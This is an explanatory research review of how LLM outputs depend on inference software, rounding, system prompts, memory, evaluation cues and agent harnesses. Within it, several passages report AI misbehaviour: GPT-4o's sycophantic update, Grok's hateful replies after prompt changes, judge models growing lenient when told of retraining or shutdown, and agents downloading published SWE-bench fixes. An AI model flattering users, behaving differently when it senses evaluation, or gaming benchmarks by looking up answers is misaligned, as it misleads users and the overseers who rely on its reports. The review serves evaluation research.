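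The size of the effect varies with the benchmark and the model. Each problem on AIME'24 is worth 3.33 points, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. Two models that do not write long chains of reasoning had standard deviations below two points even on AIME'24. Longer responses have more places where a near-tie between tokens can change the outcome, and Yuan and colleagues found that the two most likely tokens often had very close probabilities in reasoning models.

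The text changed much more often than the scores did. On MATH500, the text differed in at least one of the twelve BF16 settings for more than 90% of the problems, compared with 2.2% in FP32. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du and Khan, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on the same hardware and found that 49% to 100% of prompts led to different text, depending on the model and benchmark.

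Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested several of these causes separately. In one experiment, Verma ran a prompt on Qwen3-8B by itself, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical copies, and among 128 mixed prompts. Only the batch of eight changed the response, starting at token 58. When Verma repeated the sweep five times, the model gave the same response throughout. The first sweep shows that batching can change a greedy response, but not how often it does.

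In a better-controlled experiment, Verma stayed within one engine and swapped the kernel that computes attention, the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. With responses of up to 512 tokens, the swap changed the text on 55% of 256 mathematics prompts. Repeated runs with the same kernel differed on less than 1%, so ordinary variation between runs cannot explain the result.

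Verma also measured how reusing stored results affected accuracy, with three models and five separate sets of 200 questions. Reuse changed between 34% and 47% of the texts, but average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for every model. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, and a similar or slightly larger share went from wrong to right. Whether behaviour supervenes on weights and input therefore depends on what counts as behaviour. Average accuracy very nearly supervenes on them, though the exact text clearly does not. This is somewhat reassuring for an evaluator, but it doesn't help a person whose answer became wrong.

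### Different engines, defaults and templates

Larger gaps appear when researchers compare whole inference engines, but rounding explains only part of them. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models in five engines, with Hugging Face's transformers library as a reference. They used greedy decoding, FP16, the same type of GPU and a batch size of one. The widest gap was 16.6 percentage points on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.47% in the reference library and 61.87% in the engine Ollama.

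The researchers then removed suspected causes one at a time. Ollama had been adding a start-of-text token, even though they had prepared the prompt themselves and asked for no changes. Ollama also applied a *repetition penalty*, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. The engine LMDeploy added the same start token for this model.

| Software | GSM8K score | Change made | Score after the change |
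|---|---|---|---|
| transformers | 78.47 | none | – |
| vLLM | 78.32 | none | – |
| SGLang | 78.24 | none | – |
| llama.cpp | 78.24 | none | – |
| LMDeploy | 73.54 | remove the start token | 78.24 |
| Ollama | 61.87 | remove the start token | 69.22 |
| Ollama | 61.87 | turn off the repetition penalty | 73.54 |

After LMDeploy's extra token was removed, all the programs except Ollama scored within a quarter of a point of each other. Pape and colleagues report Ollama's two corrections separately, so the table does not show their combined effect.

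These cases are consistent with the local thesis on its wide reading. The copies did not have the same base, because the engine had changed it without notice. An extra start token changes the input, and a repetition penalty changes the decoding settings.

Some differences remained after these corrections. On GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, turning off Ollama's reuse of stored results raised the same model's score by 3.54 points, or seven questions. Changing how LMDeploy handled exact ties lowered the score by the same amount. When two tokens have equal scores, the reference library picks the one with the lower number in the vocabulary, but LMDeploy's choice depends on the timing of its cores. Chance does affect the choice here, because the rule "choose the most probable token" doesn't settle ties. No single numerical optimisation consistently raised or lowered scores.

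In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the five models ranked in the same order as in the reference library. The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA, where DeepSeek's model scored one question ahead of Qwen3 4B instead of five behind. The success rate of attempts to break DeepSeek's safeguards also differed by 8.9 percentage points between engines. The researchers traced causes only for GSM8K and GPQA, so this gap could come from rounding, defaults or both.

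Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, tried to measure how much of the variation comes from the software. They ran three models of about a billion parameters through five software frameworks, six benchmarks and four sets of decoding settings, from greedy decoding to each framework's defaults. The variance in scores between frameworks was 0.00074 under greedy decoding, which is 39% of the 0.00190 under the defaults.

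That 39% is the share of the variation *between frameworks* that remains after removing the effects of sampling and different default settings. Most of the overall differences in scores come from the models and benchmarks. Not all of this remainder comes from rounding. Ollama used a converted copy of the weights from its own library and built the prompt in its own way. LangChain, another of the frameworks, used the same loaded model as the baseline but prepared prompts differently.

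The results also depended heavily on the model. Under greedy decoding, Llama differed from the baseline by an average of about 0.05 in both Ollama and LangChain, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Gemma, no framework differed by more than about 0.01. vLLM matched the baseline almost perfectly for Llama and Gemma but differed by 0.025 for Qwen.

Masoudian and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to vLLM's kernels, because the weights and number format were the same. Another possible cause is a repetition penalty. According to their list of default settings, the baseline software applies a penalty of 1.1 to Qwen and none to the other two models, while vLLM applies none to any of them. They don't include the penalty among the settings they say they fixed for greedy decoding. If the penalty stayed on, it would explain why only Qwen was affected, and the result would be another case of different decoding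 settings.

Readers of published results can seldom make such distinctions. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 conference papers that ran language models locally but provided no code. Only 36% of these papers named the inference engine.

### Removing the variation and what it costs

Defenders of the local thesis can accept all of these results and call them faults of implementation. On their view, if a server's answer to the same question changes with how busy it is, engineers should repair the server. Batch-invariant kernels make this repair by adding the terms of each sum in the same order whatever the batch size, and the 1,000 identical responses about Feynman show that it works. vLLM's *batch invariance* documentation describes a mode that does this and turns off some optimisations.

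The main drawback of making outputs reproducible is lower speed. In Thinking Machines' test, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short responses normally and 42 seconds with the better batch-invariant version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for the engine SGLang. Gond and colleagues found that when one request out of eleven needed a reproducible answer, SGLang ran the whole batch through the slower kernels, and its output fell by more than half, from 931 tokens per second to 415.

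LLM-42 generates text with the fast kernels and then rechecks it in blocks of a fixed size. If a token fails the check, the system returns to the last token that passed and continues from there. More than half of requests need no correction. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the sizes of the jobs sent to the kernels, which gave 15–324% more output than batch-invariant kernels. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more delay for its deterministic kernels, on fixed hardware and software.

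Another option is higher precision, but FP32 needs roughly twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 but does every calculation in FP32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of responses differed between settings. Because LayerCast leaves the stored weights in BF16, this result is evidence that the differences come from the arithmetic. Higher precision only makes rounding less likely to change the output, whereas a fixed order of addition removes the dependence on batch size.

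An inference engine's deterministic mode can still give different scores for the same weights and input. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang by varying the batch size, how the engine divided the prompt, and whether it reused stored results. They required every score to match to the last bit, which is stricter than requiring the same token. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B and one attention kernel, it matched in 193 of 296 comparisons across batches and in none of 90 when the engine divided the prompt differently. Their own engine, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they wrote a computer-checked proof that scheduling and stored results cannot change its scores, given some assumptions about the kernels and compiler. Vosti is faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower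 than vLLM and SGLang in their normal modes.

### The ideal function and the running program

In their reply, the defenders assume that "the model" is the mathematical function defined by the weights and architecture, and that a server only approximates it. We treat pocket calculators this way: if one divides 1 by 3, multiplies by 3 and displays 0.9999999, we don't conclude that the correct answer depends on the calculator. Joshi and colleagues call the language-model equivalent an "oracle" with infinitely precise arithmetic. For the oracle, weights and input fix the probabilities and, given a rule for breaking ties, the text produced by greedy decoding.

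Every benchmark score and safety result comes from a program that rounds, so nobody has tested the exact function that a model's weights would compute without rounding. Developers also train models in rounded arithmetic, so it is not obvious that the exact function is the one they meant to build. When a calculator shows 0.9999999, we know the right answer is 1. But when rounding determines whether a model writes "New York City" or "Queens", neither answer is a mistake, and the only reason to call one of them the model's real answer is that the exact function would have produced it.

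Two programs that share weights can also count as different models for some purposes, because small differences between them can have consequences. In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses, and training software adjusts the weights according to how good the responses were. The two jobs often run in different software, which computes slightly different probabilities from the same weights. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, this mismatch was followed by a collapse in the model's reward partway through training. Training went smoothly when the researchers corrected for the mismatch, and also when they made the two programs compute exactly the same probabilities.

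Joshi and colleagues reject both pictures of a fixed function. They hold that a language model is a probability distribution over responses, and that insisting on one response per prompt hides important behaviour, including rare but dangerous responses. On this view, the local thesis comes closer to holding. In the near-tie that Yuan and colleagues recorded, greedy decoding switched from "know" to "have", but the probability of "know" fell only from 49.75% to 46.64%. Sampling from the two distributions would give slightly different frequencies. Rounding changes the distribution, so it does not strictly supervene on weights and input, but runs with the same weights and input have similar distributions at each step.

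Their objection to deterministic kernels is weaker, because such kernels still allow sampling. SGLang lets users set a seed for each request, so a researcher can draw a thousand varied responses and later reproduce any of them. Rounding differences are a poor substitute for sampling. Eight of the 1,000 responses about Feynman said "New York City" because of how the server had grouped its work, so their frequency doesn't show whether the model gave those words a probability of 0.8%.

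An evaluator who wants to know which mathematics problems a set of weights can solve may reasonably consider only the ideal function, since carefully built inference engines score within a fraction of a point of one another on a large benchmark. Explaining why a system produced one particular sentence requires considering the running program. Qin and colleagues call that program's inference deterministic if, under a fixed *configuration*, two requests with the same prompt and the same state of the random number generator must produce identical scores and tokens for as long as both run. The configuration includes the weights, the number formats and everything about the hardware and software that affects the computed values.

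This definition excludes other users from the base, as the local thesis requires, but includes the engine and the GPU. It does not require the scores to be correct. A program could meet it while departing from the ideal function in the same way every time, so two programs on different hardware could each be consistent and still give different scores. Someone who downloads the weights therefore has only part of what fixes the text.

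## How system prompts, memory and cues in the text change behaviour

Rounding changes a response mainly where two tokens are nearly tied. Changing the text around a question can shift the probabilities much further without changing the weights. An operator can change this text by editing a system prompt, a user by mentioning what the answer is for, and the service's software by adding a saved note.

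### Fifteen countries and five writing tasks

Some researchers treat a model's preferences as a stable property of the model. They ask it to choose between two options, repeat this for thousands of pairs, and build a ranking from the choices. Kerche, Zook and Graham asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million such questions about places and concluded that ChatGPT systematically favours the Global North, a grouping of mostly richer countries. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, ran a smaller version of this test and varied the piece of writing the model had to produce.

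The study used five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model compared 15 countries, seven from the Global North and eight from the Global South, on six traits. Four traits were matters of taste (better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people, a more interesting culture) and two were more factual (more democratic, higher life expectancy).

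The neutral prompt contained only the question. Each of the other four versions began with a line presenting the task as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and ended with an instruction to choose a country as part of that task. The model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before it chose. With 105 pairs of countries, both orders of the options and 20 repeats, each model received 126,000 prompts. Trhlik and colleagues call the writing task the "deployment context", but it is much narrower than the deployment context in the global thesis, because the tools, users and oversight did not vary.

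To compare two writing tasks on one trait, they used the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test. Take a pair of countries k, such as Brazil and Kenya. Let aₖ be the number of times the first country won in the first writing task, Eₖ the number we would expect if the task made no difference, and Vₖ the variance of that number. In its basic form, the test statistic is

χ² = (Σₖ (aₖ − Eₖ))² / Σₖ Vₖ

A large value means chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the tasks. The formula adds the differences before squaring, so the test can miss real changes when a shift towards the first country in one pair cancels a shift away from it in another.

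Ten pairs of writing tasks and six traits give 60 comparisons per model. At a threshold of p < 0.05, about three of them would be significant by chance. The actual numbers were 15 for Llama-3.1-8B, 20 for Mistral, 21 for Qwen, 22 for Llama-3.3-70B and 33 for Claude. Across all five models, 111 of the 300 comparisons (37%) were significant.

These counts do not measure how large the changes were. Claude's answers about life expectancy differed significantly in six of ten comparisons, but in 104 of the 105 pairs the same country won every time the model was consistent. The exception was Saudi Arabia and the United States, whose life expectancies are close.

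The changes were larger on matters of taste. Trhlik and colleagues measured a model's bias as the average rank of the southern countries minus that of the northern ones. Llama-3.3-70B favoured the North in every writing task, but the gap was 2.68 positions under the neutral prompt and 0.67 in the video script. Mistral, Qwen and Claude leaned towards the South on these traits. Compared with its own average, each of the five models moved towards the North under the neutral prompt and towards the South in the video script. An auditor who uses only the neutral prompt will therefore tend to overstate how far a model favours the North.

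### Changing the task and changing the wording

Models also react to details of a prompt that should not matter, such as the order of the options or the choice of synonyms. To check whether this sensitivity explained their result, Trhlik and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B with reworded instructions ("composing" a Reddit post instead of "writing" one), at other sampling temperatures, and without reasoning before the choice.

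| What differed between the two sets of answers | Significant comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing task, original wording | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Writing task, alternative wording | 31 of 60 | 52% |
| Writing task, no reasoning allowed | 41 of 60 | 68% |
| Wording only | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature only | 8 of 150 | 5% |

The result for temperature is what chance would produce, and the result for wording is not far above it. A separate test on the countries' ranks, corrected for the number of comparisons, did detect an effect of wording in 8.9% of cases, compared with 35.6% for the writing task. The effect of the writing task also remained when the wording was changed and when the reasoning was removed, so it does not depend on a particular phrase or on what the model wrote before choosing.

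Format may still matter in other settings. The controls used one model and one alternative set of instructions, which changed only a few words. Before testing, the researchers also discarded every choice that changed when they swapped the order of the two countries. For Llama-3.3-70B, this removed 18% of choices, though some would have changed anyway because of random sampling. Pape and colleagues found that even one unwanted start token can lower a model's score.

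Someone who believes in stable preferences could reasonably reply that a professional writer might praise Brazil in a video script and Switzerland in a school essay without changing their mind, because the two audiences expect different things. Trhlik and colleagues accept that they did not separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers about the user's expectations, but they say the answers depend on context in either case. A newspaper that publishes the answers needs to know only that they depend on context, but a researcher who wants to know what, if anything, the model prefers apart from any task needs to separate the two explanations.

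### Exchange rates between outcomes

The same paper tests a more ambitious claim, by Mazeika and colleagues, that large models have coherent systems of values from which one can read off exchange rates, such as how much money a model would trade for a life. Each of the five models chose between pairs from a list of 50 outcomes involving human lives, money, animals, world events, power for AI systems and the model's own survival. Trhlik and colleagues then fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model, which gives each outcome i a utility μᵢ and a noise level σᵢ. In its standard form, the probability that the model chooses i over j is

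P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They set the utility of "no change" to zero in every writing task, so that the numbers could be compared.

The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between writing tasks. The rankings from any two tasks had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Smaller differences were less stable, and 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. In a school essay, Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions in a video script and for none in the other three tasks.

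For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the smallest, and the typical difference between two tasks was a factor of 1.55. The largest factors, such as those over 150 for some pairs in Mistral, deserve little weight. The exchange rate is the ratio of two utilities, |μᵢ/μⱼ|, so it becomes huge when the second is close to zero, even if neither has changed much. The controls for wording and temperature covered only the country task, so it is harder to tell how much of the variation in exchange rates is noise.

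### Two changes to Grok's instructions

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects, such as business software. Its developer, xAI, said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic (VentureBeat, *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*). Newsday (2025) reported that the person was an employee. xAI did not disclose the exact wording, but it promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review.

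In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed a code update made at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, which unexpectedly restored old instructions for 16 hours. xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

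xAI identified the harmful lines through *ablations*, tests that remove parts of a system to see what changes. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI said that these lines led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. If so, the instructions were only part of the cause, since the same line about tone might have done no harm in a polite thread. xAI published no figures from the ablations, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each line contributed.

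### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

ChatGPT began flattering users in April 2025 after its weights changed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company released a new version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April after further training. The reinforcement learning included an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new model also validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

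OpenAI's first repair was to edit the system prompt, late on Sunday 27 April. It started restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. Until then, the new weights had run under two system prompts, and OpenAI says that switching to the second quickly removed much of the harm.

This order of events made the cause hard to identify. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, who said the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Leaked prompts seemed to confirm this. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports that the earlier prompt included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", and the later one an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". But Steven Adler, a former safety researcher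 at OpenAI, told Goldman that the problem came from how developers train these models.

OpenAI's full account supports Adler's view of the main cause, but it does not rule out that the earlier system prompt made the flattery worse. The company seems to have thought that its training techniques and system prompts both needed work, because it had already promised changes to both in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

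### Why users could not tell a prompt change from a weight change

A user of ChatGPT or Grok sees the message q they sent and the response y they received, but neither the weights W nor the system prompt p. Suppose the responses become more flattering overnight. If the company changed the prompt to p′, the user is now seeing samples from the first of these distributions, and if it retrained the model to get new weights W′, from the second:

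P(y | W, p′ + q)

P(y | W′, p + q)

If the two distributions are the same for every message the user tries, the user can't tell them apart, however many conversations they have. In practice, the user can't tell similar distributions apart either, because one person sees too few responses to detect a small difference. The distributions can easily be similar, because developers can often either ask for a style in the prompt or train the model to produce it.

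The timing of a change in behaviour also isn't enough to establish its cause. Elon Musk had announced a significantly improved Grok a few days before the July incident, so it was natural to suspect a new model.

Extracting the system prompt is of limited help, because a prompt printed by a model is just another output. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* describes a user who appears to have obtained the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of the chatbot. Willison points out that the model may instead have searched the web and found the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4. Publication is also unreliable if the company does it by hand. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts, but the line about political correctness that it blamed in July did not appear in the history of its published prompts.

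Even a genuine prompt would show only that the prompt had changed, and the weights might have changed too. To separate the two causes, one would send the same messages to all four combinations of old or new weights with the old or new prompt. OpenAI and xAI could do this with their own models, but outsiders would need both sets of weights. An API lets them choose the system prompt but may not run the same weights as the app.

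### Conversation history and memory

Stored memory can make the model's input differ between two people who send the same message to the same service on the same day. OpenAI says, without giving figures, that stored memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

Memory may have affected the GPT-4o update both through the notes about a user that enter the input and through training, which affects how the model responds to those notes. OpenAI lists better use of memory among the changes it combined in the April update. Restoring the old weights would undo what the model had learned about using such notes but would leave the notes in place.

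An experiment could measure the effect of the notes by comparing three sessions with the same weights, system prompt and message. In the first, memory is off. In the second, the service retrieves its notes about the user. In the third, memory is off, but the researcher inserts the same notes at the same point, with the same markers, so the token sequence matches that of the second. A difference between the first two sessions would show that the latest message and the weights do not fix the output. On the wide reading of the local thesis, the second and third sessions should have the same output distribution, apart from rounding. Only someone who can see what the service retrieved can set up the third session.

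Evaluators often avoid the problem by starting every session without memory, as Pu and colleagues did when they compared ChatGPT's website with the API. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the results may not hold for a patient who has used the chatbot for months. Tests that leave out earlier turns of a conversation have the same limitation. xAI said that Grok's instructions reinforced whatever leanings users had already triggered in a thread, so a test that starts a new thread for each question would have missed this effect.

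### Recognising a test and acting on it

Some text suggests to a model that it is being tested or that its response will have particular consequences. Evaluators worry that a model will behave well only when it receives such a cue. Two different measurements bear on this. One is whether the model recognises the situation, which researchers look for in its reasoning or ask it about directly. The other is whether the cue changes what the model does. If c is the cue, s the rest of the input and A the behaviour of interest, then the effect on behaviour is

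Δ = P(A | W, s with c) − P(A | W, s without c)

A model can recognise a cue without acting on it, as Claude Mythos 5 did when Anthropic made a transcript look less like a simulation, and it can respond to a cue it never mentions. Evaluators therefore can't tell whether their results are misleading from how often, if ever, a model writes "this looks like a test". To find out, they need to compare its behaviour with and without the cue.

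### Judges told what their verdicts would lead to

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for models that grade other models' responses. Developers often use such judges because human graders are slow and expensive. The researchers collected 1,520 responses to questions from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and a general one, MT-Bench. The responses were divided equally among good answers, subtly harmful or flawed answers, refusals and openly harmful answers. Three judges (Qwen2.5-72B, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek-V3) labelled each response safe or unsafe.

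Only the judge's system prompt varied. The user message always contained the same question, response and required verdict format. The baseline system prompt was one sentence telling the judge it was a helpful assistant. The other three versions each added a short passage about the evaluation. One said that models with low scores would be retrained, another that they would be permanently shut down, and the third that models with high scores would be deployed to millions of users. These consequences applied to the model being graded, not to the judge.

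The largest effect on the safety benchmarks was in DeepSeek-R1's verdicts on the subtly harmful responses from HarmBench. It labelled 33.1% of them unsafe under the baseline prompt and 23.3% when told about deployment. The average effects were much smaller. The table below shows the change in the percentage of responses labelled unsafe, averaged over the four kinds of response. A negative number means the judge became more lenient.

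| Benchmark | Judge | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Qwen2.5-72B | −2.5 | −3.0 | −2.7 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | −3.9 | −2.0 | −2.8 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | −3.3 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| WildGuard | Qwen2.5-72B | −0.2 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | −1.3 | −1.5 | +2.2 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | −1.8 | −1.2 | −1.8 |

All three judges were more lenient on HarmBench, but the results on WildGuard were mixed. Gupta and colleagues call the leniency consistent and report averages across the two benchmarks of −2.2 to −3.5 points for every judge and condition. The detailed results from which the table is calculated do not support averages that large.

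They also argue that leniency dominates, since 58 of 72 comparisons showed a fall or no change, which would be very unlikely if rises and falls were equally common. The detailed results contain 46 falls, ten comparisons with no change and 16 rises, which gives 56 rather than 58. Falls are still much more common than rises, but the comparisons are not independent, because all three conditions share one baseline. If a judge was unusually strict in the baseline run, it would look lenient in all three conditions.

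Each judge saw each response once per condition, so the experiment does not show how often verdicts change when the prompt stays the same. Such changes should be less common for Qwen and DeepSeek-V3, which ran at temperature zero, and any caused by rounding should go in both directions. On HarmBench's subtly harmful responses, each of these two judges labelled 58 of 150 unsafe under the baseline prompt and 49 when told about retraining. The same drop in two different judges is reasonable evidence that the system prompt had an effect.

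It is less clear that the *consequences* had an effect. Gupta and colleagues expected the prospect of deployment to make judges stricter. They suggest that it instead made them more lenient on HarmBench because training had taught them to avoid conflict. A simpler possibility is that any extra passage beginning "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" would have shifted the verdicts. Testing an irrelevant passage of similar length would have separated these explanations, but they did not do this.

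DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The researchers searched this reasoning for words related to the consequences and report no matches in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that the judge acted on the information without acknowledging it, so someone reading the reasoning would not notice the bias. They may be right, but the lack of any matches is surprising because the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which would probably appear occasionally in discussions of dangerous chemicals and other hazards. The detailed results also list only 3,460 verdicts from this judge in the three conditions. Someone should check that the search was working before relying on the result.

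Gupta and colleagues call the shift "evaluation faking", which also goes beyond the evidence. Their experiment does not show that a judge was trying to protect another model or recognised anything about its own situation.

### Latest message and full input

The judges received the same user message and, as far as the experiment could ensure, ran the same weights. If their verdicts changed with the system prompt, then output does not supervene on the weights and the latest message. The experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues, which also varied only the system prompt, gives stronger evidence for this conclusion because the effects on Claude were much larger.

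The country experiment isn't evidence against the local thesis, even on its narrow reading, because the line naming the writing task was in the user's latest message and the thesis allows different messages to get different answers. The experiment does count against the idea that a model has one ranking of countries that it expresses whatever the task, though the weights may still fix a separate ranking for each task.

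None of these studies could have refuted the claim that behaviour supervenes on the weights plus the full input, because all of them changed the full input. A test of that claim has to keep every token the same, as the second and third memory sessions would. If the responses in those two sessions differed by more than rounding and sampling could explain, the first thing to check would be whether the service had added text that nobody recorded.

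## How much of a score comes from the model and how much from its harness

An agent's later inputs depend on its earlier actions and on how its surroundings responded, so two agents with the same weights and task can be reading very different text by their fiftieth step. Some researchers have found that changing the harness affects scores more than changing the model does, while others have found that it hardly affects them.

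### How one action shapes the next input

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, describe an agent's work as a loop. Let sₜ be the state of the task at step t, including the history, the files and the remaining budget. The harness h builds a context cₜ from that state, and the model m responds with an action aₜ. The harness then carries out the action, which produces an observation oₜ and a new state:

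cₜ = C_h(sₜ)

aₜ ~ π_m(· | cₜ)

(oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U_h(· | sₜ, aₜ; x)

Here x is the task and π_m is the model's response distribution. The harness also includes a stopping rule that ends the loop. The model appears only in the second line, and the harness appears in the first and third. The third line also depends on the environment, such as a website or a folder of code.

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a program that handles dates. In one run, it searches the code for "parse_date" and gets two files. In another, it searches for "date" and gets 400 results, but the harness keeps only the first 50, which don't include the right file. Changing one word in the command has changed the agent's next input by thousands of tokens. Zhu and colleagues point out that a small difference between inference engines can spread through a trajectory in the same way. If two runs had a 2% chance of diverging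 at each step, only 13% of pairs would still match after 100 steps.

Runs that diverge can still reach the same result, because a failed test or an error message gives the model a reason to change its approach. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that agents were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed when they had corrected a mistake partway through, though stronger agents may be better both at correcting mistakes and at succeeding.

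In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) regard the harness as the system's controller, since the model receives only what the harness puts in its context, and argue that recovery from errors is a property of the harness alone. A case from *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counts against the claim about recovery. The Goose harness has no dedicated tool for reading text files. Qwen3.8-27B tried to call one 68 times in 261 runs, whereas other models read the files through the command line. Since all the models used the same harness, the difference in recovery came from the models.

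### Live and fixed environments

BrowseComp's results depend on what is on the web on the day of the test, so *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a fixed collection of 100,195 documents instead. To build it, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 look for pages that supported the known answers to BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, and 14 students spent over 400 hours checking them. The researchers also added pages that looked relevant but lacked the evidence, to keep the search difficult. Only 830 questions were kept, which may have made the test easier, because each has evidence that o3 or a student could find.

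Because the documents were fixed, the researchers could change the search tool while keeping the questions, documents and instructions the same. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25, a traditional method that matches words, and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares meanings. With the same change, Claude Opus 4 rose from 15.5% to 36.1%. A fixed environment therefore makes a test repeatable, but the score still depends on the search tool as well as the model. Whether the search tool is part of the agent or part of its conditions depends on the candidate boundary.

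Live web access can also raise an agent's score by letting it look up the answer instead of solving the problem. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, whose problems already have solutions online. In early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. Kapoor and colleagues identified eight cases in which agents doing web research found the benchmark's answers online.

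### Dividing the variation into four parts

To measure how much the harness matters, Wang and colleagues ran every combination of five open-weight models and five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. They write the average score of model m in harness h on run σ as

y_mhσ = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε_mhσ

The grand mean μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect α_m is model m's average score minus μ, and the harness effect β_h is harness h's average score minus μ. The interaction γ_mh is the average score for model m with harness h, minus the sum μ + α_m + β_h. The last term, ε_mhσ, is a single run's score minus the average for its model-harness pair.

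An invented example with two models, two harnesses and two runs of each pair shows how this works. All the scores are made up.

| Invented scores | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72, 68 | 62, 58 | 65 |
| Model B | 42, 38 | 48, 44 | 43 |
| Harness's average | 55 | 53 | 54 |

Model A's effect is 65 − 54 = 11, and harness 1's is 55 − 54 = 1. Adding these to the grand mean predicts 66 for the pair, but its average is 70, so the interaction is 4. The first run scored 2 more than that average, so

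72 = 54 + 11 + 1 + 4 + 2

In this example, each component has the same size in all eight scores and only its sign changes. Squaring each component and adding over the eight scores gives:

- Model: 8 × 11² = 968
- Harness: 8 × 1² = 8
- Interaction: 8 × 4² = 128
- Repeated runs: 8 × 2² = 32

The total is 1,136, which matches the sum of the squared distances of the scores from 54. The model therefore accounts for 85.2% of the variation, the harness for 0.7%, the interaction between them for 11.3% and repeated runs for 2.8%.

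The harness's share looks negligible because its effect is an average over models. Moving from harness 1 to harness 2 lowers model A's score by ten points and raises model B's by six, an average loss of two. If model B had gained ten, the harness effect would be zero, although the choice of harness would still matter a great deal to anyone using either model.

The results for the real tasks were as follows.

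| Share of variation | Model | Harness | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Searching patient histories | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Data workflows | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Browser tasks | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

Some of the measured interaction is noise, because an average of three runs still contains some luck. In a grid of this size, the expected noise in the interaction column is 16/50 of the value in the last column. That accounts for 12.7 of the 14.1 points of interaction measured for data workflows, but only 2.6 of the 9.4 for browser tasks.

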